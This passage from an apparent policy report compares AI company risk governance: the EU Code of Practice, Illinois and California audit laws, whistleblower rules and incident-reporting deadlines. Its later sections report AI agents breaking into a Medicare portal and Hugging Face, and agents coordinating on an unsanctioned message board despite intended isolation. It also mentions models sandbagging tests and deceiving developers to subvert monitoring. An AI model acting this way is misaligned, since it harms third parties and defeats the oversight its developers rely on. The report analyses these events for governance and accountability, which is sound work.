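Now suppose the laboratory has no chief risk officer. A head of safety monitors the risks and reports to the head of research, who owns the risk during training, has promised a finished model by June, and sets his budget and pay. He has the same doubts about the two-day test, but he must take them to her, and if she disagrees, no rule requires the objection to go any higher. The chief executive and the directors receive a report that places the model in tier 1. With a five-point margin the report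 is accurate, and it gives them no reason to ask about a longer test. The head of safety can't easily run one himself, since the research department controls the chips and the unfiltered version of the model. If he never puts his doubts in writing, an auditor will later find no record of them, and the launch will appear orderly.

The head of research may sincerely believe that five points are enough, but she is judging an objection to her own work. The laboratory would also lose the presumption, because it has no executive who monitors the risks without also running research or product development. It could still argue that it had defined its responsibilities clearly, as the opening of Measure 8.1 requires. If the head of safety reported to the chief executive instead, his objection would reach someone who could overrule the head of research, but it might still not reach the directors.

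### What changed after the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, might have let the laboratory keep both this reporting line and the presumption. Companies could adopt either a detailed arrangement much like the final one or any one of four general schemes. Two of these were the relevant sections of international risk management standards, and the others were the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model and the "Govern 2" part of the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Govern 2 calls for documented roles, training and executive responsibility, but not for a risk officer who stays out of research. The final Code removed all four alternatives. Its recitals say only that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover its provisions.

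In other places the final text is weaker:

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | A board committee | A board committee or one or more independent bodies |
| Help for the chief risk officer | A central risk function and other teams, as appropriate | Not mentioned, apart from the general duty on resources |
| Independence of internal audit | Organisationally independent of the executives | Not mentioned |
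| Quality of internal assurance | Must follow industry best practice, such as the profession's global standards | Must be "appropriate" |
| Assessment of the framework | Goes to the board's supervisory side or another independent body within five business days | No general duty to send it to them |

The deletion about internal audit seems the most serious. Assurance must still go to the board or another independent body, but a company could apparently qualify for the presumption with an audit department whose head depends on the chief executive for pay and promotion. The AI Office could argue that such an arrangement is not "appropriate", which it would not have needed to do under the draft.

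The drafters were under pressure to cut paperwork. Providers had complained about the number of assessments in the second draft, and in the third the drafters said they expected to streamline this part further. That may be why they dropped the five-day rule, though sending directors an existing document is little work. For a large company, the final version is on balance stricter about separating the risk officer from the business and looser about everyone meant to check on the executives.

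### Two proposals for AI companies

The Code's arrangement resembles one that Schuett (2022) described in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* for research laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind and for large technology companies. In his first line, responsibility rises from the leader of a single project to one top executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advised against splitting that final responsibility between several executives because it dilutes accountability. The Code permits such a split, and the invented laboratory uses one.

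For the second line, Schuett proposed a risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with a chief risk officer solely accountable for the risk management process. This officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, giving them the access to directors that the Code leaves out. Schuett thought large technology companies should expand the responsibilities of their existing risk teams, which mostly dealt with business risks such as lawsuits, instead of setting up a separate team for AI. Laboratories usually had no such team and would have to create one or assign the work to people in other teams. An independent ethics board could share the internal auditors' work in the third line.

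In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide risk governance into six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, culture, board oversight, audit, and external transparency. Their chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process but must never own a risk. If the officer did, they argue, deadlines and performance targets would probably take priority over safety, because no senior person would be free of those pressures.

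The paper is more specific than Measure 8.1 about how executives should decide. It calls for a senior committee dedicated to risk, clear rules for approving or stopping a project, and a procedure for quickly alerting senior managers to a sudden change in risk. It also proposes a risk register, a continuously updated list in which every risk has a named owner, a level before and after safeguards, and a plan of action. The Code instead assigns ownership to the people who run a business activity. In the invented laboratory, the pathogen risk passes from the head of research to the head of product as the launch approaches, and each might assume that the other had questioned the two-day test. With a register, one of them would have to be the named owner at any given time.

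### Does the scheme suit an AI company?

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces risk, although it is popular. In a 2015 survey of about 14,500 internal auditors, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk to an acceptable level or keeps directors properly informed. The closest was a study of Denmark's 500 largest companies, in which first- and second-line practices were associated with better financial performance. We can infer little from this about harm to the public. Schuett notes that researchers can't run randomised trials on company structures, and that companies apply the model too differently to compare easily. The case for the model therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, in which critics have found several weak points.

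One problem is that the people who understand a new AI model best are usually the ones who built it, and they work in the first line. Critics of the three lines model in finance, whom Schuett cites, observed that second-line staff often lacked the skills to challenge the business. An AI company could have its safety researchers report to the chief risk officer, but Schuett advises against giving second-line duties to technical safety teams in general, since they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that followed this advice would have to train risk managers in AI or AI specialists in risk management.

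This objection is weaker for some questions than for others. A risk officer doesn't need to know how to build a model to ask why a test lasted only two days. But to find out whether a model deliberately underperformed on the test, the officer needs specialists whose careers don't depend on the head of research. The Code's duty to provide staff and knowledge could cover these specialists, if the AI Office is willing to say how many are enough.

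Even an expert risk officer can judge only the information they receive. Schuett notes that second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Campos and colleagues describe the same problem further up the company, where managers at each level have an incentive to pass on good news. If each of four levels passed on 80% of the bad news it received, only about 41% would reach the top. These figures are invented, but the loss compounds whatever the exact rate. The best remedy is to give the risk officer direct access to raw test results and to the model itself. Measure 8.2 supports this by listing information among the resources, but it doesn't specify raw results, so the company would have to write that access into its own rules.

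Adding more people may also make each of them less careful. Schuett quotes the critics' complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The product team may relax because it expects the risk officer to catch any mistake, while the risk officer relies on the auditors. Schuett answers that unassigned risks are worse, and that a clear division of work reveals them. This is persuasive only if the division assigns responsibilities to named individuals. The Code requires the company to define responsibilities clearly, but it allows several owners, monitoring executives and overseeing bodies for the same risk. A company that wants to avoid the problem should combine the Code's arrangement with something like the register.

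The hardest case is a founder who is the laboratory's chief executive, directs its research, chairs its board and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. The company can meet the separation rule because its chief risk officer runs neither research nor product, yet that officer's only superior runs both. Schuett relies on the board as the final check because it can replace a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety. This founder could replace the board first. An independent body would be a stronger check if the founder could neither appoint nor dismiss its members, but the Code does not make that a condition.

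## Who checks that the company's risk management works?

In the disputed launch, the head of internal audit could check whether the chief risk officer's objection had reached the directors. That check would not have shown whether a two-day test was long enough, or whether the filter still worked once customers were using the model. People call all three kinds of check "audits", but each covers something different, and a company can do well on one and badly on another.

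### Four kinds of check

| Check | Question | Evidence in the pathogen example |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What can the model do, with and without its safeguards? | The share of planning tasks that people complete with its help |
| Compliance audit | Did the company do what its written framework requires? | Test records, dates and signatures |
| Control audit | Do the company's controls work in practice? | Whether the filter runs in every product, and whether staff respond to its alerts |
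| Adequacy review | Would the framework keep the risk acceptable if the company followed it perfectly? | Whether the length of the test, the 50% limit and the safety margin make sense |

Suppose the laboratory's framework prescribes a two-day test and a margin of five percentage points. The laboratory runs the test, records a 44% task completion rate, adds five points, places the model in tier 1, installs the filter and collects every signature. A compliance auditor would find nothing to criticise. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether a two-day test can represent an attacker who has months, and might find that people given six weeks complete 65% of the tasks. In that case, the laboratory would have followed its framework exactly but sold a tier 2 model with tier 1 safeguards.

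Documents can also look sound while the controls behind them fail. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 breach at Equifax, an American credit bureau. Investigators found that Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers exploited. An auditor who only read the policies could have missed the unpatched software.

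Gomez and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, outside checks on AI companies consisted mainly of model evaluations and security certificates. They found little evidence that outsiders were examining company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

### What internal audit is for

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "internal audit". In the loose sense, it is any audit that an organisation carries out on itself. In the strict sense, used in corporate governance, it is the third line of the Three Lines Model, a specific team that reports to the board, usually to its audit committee. An engineer who reviews a colleague's test is doing an internal audit in the loose sense, but has no standing to tell the directors that the head of research is running a bad testing programme.

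Schuett argues that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and that a developer may struggle to stop a model from causing harm once it is in use. Even experts find the risks hard to assess, and developers do not seem to follow best practice in risk governance. An internal audit team could find risk management practices that do not work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett considers this an obvious first step because other industries have already worked out how to do it, but does not claim that it would be sufficient.

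Researchers have studied internal audit more than the three lines model as a whole. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. These associations don't prove much about AI, since a company's concern for control may lead it both to hire auditors and to prevent fraud. A dangerous capability may also leave no trace until someone tests for it, unlike fraud, which tends to show up in the accounts.

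Schuett also describes three limits. Audits slow the company down, senior managers can capture the auditors, and the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. The last limit seems the most serious for the adequacy review, because few auditors could explain why a two-day test underestimates what a model can do, even though almost any competent auditor could notice a missing signature.

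### How an AI company could set it up

Gomez and colleagues discuss four choices a company would face: what the auditors examine, who employs them, what they may see and how often they return.

The paper divides the scope of audits into three layers. Audits of the model itself give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities. But they need scarce specialists and can delay a release, and their findings go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new ways around safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems cover access controls, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the model's parameters. Auditors can use established methods from information technology here. They can find out whether the company would detect attempts to bypass its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. Governance audits examine who makes decisions, how staff escalate problems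 and whether the board's oversight is real. They cost the least and their findings stay current longest, but they provide little evidence of whether the technical safeguards work.

In the pathogen example, a governance audit might confirm that the right committee approved the release on the basis of the right report, even though the filter was missing from one of the company's products. A company that could afford only one layer would still be tempted to choose governance audits, because they disturb the engineers least. Gomez and colleagues consider combining all three layers the most resilient option, though also the most expensive.

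The company can staff the function with its own employees, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the organisation and can review sensitive material without it leaving the company. But outsiders may feel that the company is assessing itself, and an auditor recruited from the safety team may have to audit controls they designed. A cooling-off period would reduce that problem. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but the company must share more secrets with it, and the firm has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice.

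The paper favours an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists as needed. A company can later change how much of its internal audit it outsources. Monzo, a British digital bank, moved from a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model might undermine the company's own work) shows how such a mix can protect secrets. Gomez and colleagues describe METR as relying mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions rather than inspecting the underlying evidence directly. This limits how much an outsider can leak, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the company's answers. An internal auditor with full access could verify those answers first, making the combination stronger than either check alone.

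Auditors can have access to four levels of information. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and descriptions of controls. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and test outputs. Technical information includes logs, code and the monitoring systems themselves. In the pathogen example, an auditor with only the first two levels could confirm that a test report existed and matched the framework. The auditor would need the other two to discover that the testers had run out of time, or that nobody had read the filter's alerts for a month. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest giving different auditors different levels of access. Other options are "clean rooms", where auditors can inspect material under controlled conditions, and limits on how long or how fast they can retrieve it.

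The Institute of Internal Auditors' standards require a new risk assessment for the audit plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends a quarterly review. Across industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas annually. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three could appear between annual audits. They recommend annual audits as a baseline, best suited to governance and stable systems, and more frequent audits for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident. They also recommend rapid reviews, which give limited assurance within six to eight weeks, and continuous automated checks.

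Even a rapid review would take too long for some launches. In the release calendar described earlier, the company had less than six weeks between notifying the Commission and putting its model on sale. The auditors would have to start before the notification, or check only whether the company had kept its promises in previous launches.

### Outside evaluators under the Code

The Code asks for outside assurance to the board only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that it needs none. The Code is stricter about testing, and Appendix 3.5 (Samwald et al.) requires qualified independent external evaluators to test each systemic-risk model in addition to the company's own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience running evaluations and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need.

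The company must give external evaluators adequate time, information and access, which can include access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse what they type into the model, or the model's responses, without their permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the model to do well on them.

There are two exceptions. One is for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer than an earlier model. The other applies when the company has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has promptly notified the evaluators it identified, but still has not appointed a qualified one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the laboratory in the pathogen example widened its margin from five points to ten, the model would move to tier 2. If it kept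 the margin at five, the model's tier would not change. The Code does not specify how large the allowance must be, but the company must justify the missing evaluation in its Model Report.

Measure 3.5 requires outside testing to continue after launch, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not retaliate against them for their testing or findings as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. It can delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

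These protections are valuable because a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a blocked account has a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous flaw. But they apply to people who test models, and an evaluator could show that the pathogen filter fails without learning whether the risk officer objected to the launch. The Code comes closest to an outside audit of controls in its security rules, which call for regular independent reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, though here too the company makes the first judgement about whether its expertise is adequate.

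### The annual audit in Illinois

An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in the laws of California or New York.

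The detailed terms below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, a version that preceded final passage, so the signed law may differ in places. A company that first qualifies as a large frontier developer after the start date, or shortly before it, has 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This lets an accounting firm qualify by hiring specialists. The bill does not expressly require those specialists to work on the audit, but the report must list everyone who did.

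Under the Illinois test, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but not on terms that depend on the result. The Code instead requires that an independent evaluator not depend financially on the company. A small firm that earns 70% of its income from one developer might own none of that developer's shares and so pass the Illinois test, but it would have trouble meeting the Code's.

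The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
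- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has named responsible senior staff and given them real authority;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The two authorities can request access to the report, but the same redactions apply, so they may see less than the auditor did. The bill also exempts unredacted reports they hold from public-records requests,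 which suggests that its drafters expected them to obtain some.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to independent verification. That is a fair description of the compliance audit, and the assessment of internal controls adds part of a control audit. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's limits are strict enough. The developer must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds and must follow its own framework, so the laboratory with the two-day test could do both and receive a clean report.

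An auditor might still catch the two-day test indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If the laboratory claimed to follow a standard that called for a longer test, its two-day test would be a deviation. This works only if such a standard exists and the laboratory has committed to it.

### California's laws on auditors and verification

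California has tried to improve the supply of AI auditors without requiring companies to use them. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The other, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", AI auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for recognising them and develop procedures for suspending them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. A recognised organisation may charge market rates, but may not accept a fee that depends on its findings. Every year, it must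 report its methods and any funding changes that affect its independence to the agency and the legislature.

The law expressly makes hiring such an organisation voluntary for developers. A developer that does so gains some legal benefit, because if it is sued over harm from its model, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. This could be a reason for a company that expects such lawsuits to hire one.

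State Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, called it a first-in-the-nation framework in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law may have its main effect in Illinois, where a developer that needs a competent auditor could choose one that California has recognised. But the Illinois audit duty begins on the same day as California's deadline, so if the California agency publishes its criteria at the last moment, it will not have recognised any auditors by the time the first Illinois audits are due to start.

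### Evaluators inside the company

An annual auditor arrives after the company has made most of the year's decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could question whether a two-day test is long enough while there is still time to run a longer one.

How much evaluators add by working alongside a company's team will depend on the terms. They would need raw test results, a way to reach the directors without going through the head of research, and the freedom to tell the regulator or the public what they found. They would also need protection from removal by the people they criticise. After months with the same team, they may come to adopt its deadlines and assumptions as their own, so rotating them would help. A company can also abandon a voluntary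 pledge when the evaluators become inconvenient, whereas the Illinois audit is required by law.

### Are outside auditors good enough, and independent enough?

Few people know both how to audit an organisation and how to test a frontier model. The Code allows for this shortage with an exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator. The shortage affects some of the four checks more than others. Ordinary auditors can examine signatures, reporting lines and meeting records, and information security auditors can examine access controls and alerts. Companies need people with both skills mainly to evaluate models and to judge whether a framework is adequate. Mixed teams, such as those Gomez and colleagues describe, would reserve these specialists for that work.

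The conflict of interest that arises because the company pays its own auditor is harder to fix. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor may care more about being hired again next year. The Illinois audit provision does not specify who within the company must choose the auditor or limit how many years the same firm may serve. Having the board's audit committee hire and dismiss the auditor would at least keep those decisions away from the executives being examined. The company could also refuse to buy consulting services from its auditor. California's registry and its power to suspend a verification organisation for conflicts of interest put auditors' reputations at risk, but only if the state uses that power. A public body that assigned auditors and charged companies for them would remove the problem more completely, but none of these laws creates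 one.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which govern how an auditor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion but don't specify how much help with a pathogen is too much. Auditors can use established frameworks, such as those of NIST and the Institute of Internal Auditors, to assess systems and governance, but the only detailed text on the risk limits themselves is often the company's own. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards. Competitors know which tests are feasible, but they also share an interest in standards that all of them can already meet.

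Until there is an agreed limit, an auditor can still state what the company's own limit implies. For instance, relying on the two-day test means assuming that an attacker would give up after two days. The auditor would not judge whether the limit is adequate, but the directors and the regulator could decide whether to accept the assumption on which the launch depends.

The security objection is strongest for checks that expose the most sensitive material. A version of the model without safeguards would be dangerous if leaked, and so would detailed records of how it helped someone plan an attack. Each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. On-site review, clean rooms and background checks reduce this risk, and many compliance questions can be answered without access to the model.

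Some precautions, however, weaken the audit. Illinois would let a developer restrict the auditor's notes, while California's agency must treat a failure to keep adequate documentation as a possible ground for suspending a verification organisation. An auditor working under both laws could risk suspension in California for accepting restrictions that Illinois would allow. An auditor without notes would also have little evidence to defend a finding if the developer later disputed it. One solution would be to keep the auditor's working papers at the company, in a secure room that only the auditor and the regulator can unlock.

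## How must concerns and incidents travel up the company and out to regulators?

In the laboratory without a chief risk officer, the directors might never have heard the head of safety's doubts about the two-day test. Measure 8.3 of the Code covers the culture in which staff raise such concerns, and Commitment 9 requires the company to report serious incidents to the AI Office by fixed deadlines.

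### A healthy risk culture

Under Measure 8.3, signatories promise to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that the people who manage systemic risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. Samwald and colleagues give seven examples of indicators:

- leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff;
- staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk;
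- pay, promotion and independence encourage unbiased assessments and discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report;
- the company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find;
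- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The yearly notice is the easiest to verify because an auditor only needs to check whether the company sent it. Auditors can compare survey results from year to year, but the company writes the questions, and nervous staff may doubt that their answers are anonymous. The company can also count reports and measure its response times, but a year without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that staff were afraid to report problems.

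Some evidence exists for the other four. An auditor could check whether the head of safety's bonus depends on the launch date, or how often objections have changed launch decisions. Retaliation is harder to establish because a manager can explain a poor appraisal in many ways. An auditor may not be able to tell whether leaders mean what they tell staff about safety until a launch is at stake.

All seven are examples, joined by "and/or", so a company that lacks one does not automatically break its promise. This applies even to the example about retaliation, so an employee who fears dismissal needs legal protection.

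### Protection for whistleblowers

In the EU, whistleblowers are protected mainly by the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law they learned about through their work. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but workers may go straight to the authorities. Workers who go to the press keep their protection only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. The directive operates through national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco would probably have to rely on American law if her employer dismissed her.

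The AI Office also runs an anonymous whistleblower tool. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes it as a secure inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider, such as engineers, contractors and compliance staff. They can write in any EU language, track their report and answer questions without revealing who they are. The Office's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, and it requires people to identify themselves.

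California's SB 53 gives special protection to a narrower group. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include the head of safety but probably not a programmer who happened to see the test results. A programmer who wasn't covered would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

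Covered employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law's rules for frontier developers, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

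Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for covered employees to report concerns anonymously. The company must give the employee who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person, though the law does not expressly forbid sharing it.

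The enacted text from the Illinois General Assembly contains nearly the same rules as California's SB 53, but omits its rule on the burden of proof. It also lets employees contact the state's emergency management agency. SB 53 already includes the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly sharing that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents as going beyond California. The law firm notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions.

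Sharing reports with directors quarterly could be too slow for a launch decision. Suppose the head of safety anonymously reports his doubts about the length of a test on 10 May, before a launch on 11 June. If the company last briefed its directors in late April, it could wait until late July to tell them, about six weeks after the launch. Anonymity might not protect him, since few people would know how long the test had lasted. He would also need to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, and a doubt about the length of a test may not meet that standard. A company could solve the timing problem by promising to pass any report about a pending launch to the directors within days.

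LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, and that it is unclear what consequences a report will have once the state receives it.

### What the company must record in advance

Under Commitment 9, signatories need ways to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. The Code's recitals explain that information about a serious incident is often dispersed, and that the company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident. The Code does not prescribe particular logs, but logs for an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) would presumably have to record its instructions, its actions and any safeguards it triggered.

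The company must also look for incidents in sources outside its own systems, such as police reports, the media, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. It must tell users and the firms that build on its model how to report incidents to it or to the authorities. When it identifies risks, it must also take into account near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Its incident reports must eventually include any pattern of near misses that it can reasonably connect to the incident.

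The first report to the AI Office must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and what the company has done or recommends that the authorities do. A root cause analysis can come later. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so in the report rather than wait. Under the recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which weakens one argument lawyers might make for delay. The company must keep its documentation for at least five years.

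### The deadlines

The state deadlines below come from the statutes, including the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Rule | Event | First report due within | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's parameters | 5 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
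| The Code | Death of a person | 10 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
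| Illinois (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | discovers that risk |

The Code's deadlines also apply when the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, and they allow for exceptional circumstances. The 24-hour warnings go to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The Illinois law starts on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, but in the statute that date applies only to the framework and the audit.

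New York and Illinois appear stricter than the Code because they allow only 72 hours for most incidents, but their duty covers far fewer events. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
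- a model's deception of its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke it.

If one user died because of a model's bad medical advice, the Code would require a report within ten days. The state laws would probably not require one, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk and nobody had lost control of the model.

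The Code is also stricter about follow-up reports, since the state laws permit amended reports but don't require them. Under the Code, the company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company itself decides when this has happened, so it could postpone the final report by leaving the incident open, but it would then have to keep sending updates.

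CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain California's incident reports through public-records requests, and the New York and Illinois statutes contain similar exemptions. Each state will instead publish an annual summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what followed from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Most of the later dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

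| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent, which is researching medical spending, breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
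| 15 September | The agency informs the national cyber security centre |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports on misbehaving models, apparently without mentioning Medicare |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

OpenAI took up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email to find the incident, and at least 29 more to tell the agency. Reporting deadlines would have shortened only the second delay, because they run from when a company learns of an incident. To find the breach sooner, OpenAI would have needed to monitor its agents more closely while they worked. It found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which was possible only because it had kept records of those runs.

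Information Age gives only one date from inside OpenAI for the weeks before the email, 12 August, which refers to the security team. That date does not show when the team told the executives or the directors, so the 29 days could reflect a slow investigation, a stalled decision higher up, or both.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's published procedure for reporting misaligned models puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible". Delaying a private warning to the agency makes little sense, because the agency can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. It can make sense to delay a public announcement, which might help other attackers exploit the weakness before the agency fixes it.

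Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Code's first report works the same way. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

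The government was also slow. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, admitted that it checked the inbox only once a day and that many hoaxes were sent there. A reporting deadline achieves little if nobody reads the reports promptly.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had started that review because it had discovered that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not discover its agents' probable role until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage. It told the public in late July, Asianet Newsable reports.

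METR's independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. That much traffic should have been detectable at the time, yet the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. The Medicare breach was discovered even later, although it had happened before the attack.

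Anthropic, like OpenAI, detected incidents late. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during tests, according to Help Net Security, and Anadolu Agency reports that the tests date back to April.

### Which clocks would have run?

If both incidents had qualified under each set of rules, the first reports would have been due on these dates:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
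|---|---|---|
| OpenAI knew of its model's role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| New York and Illinois, had their laws applied | 23 July | 15 August |
| The Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 17 August |
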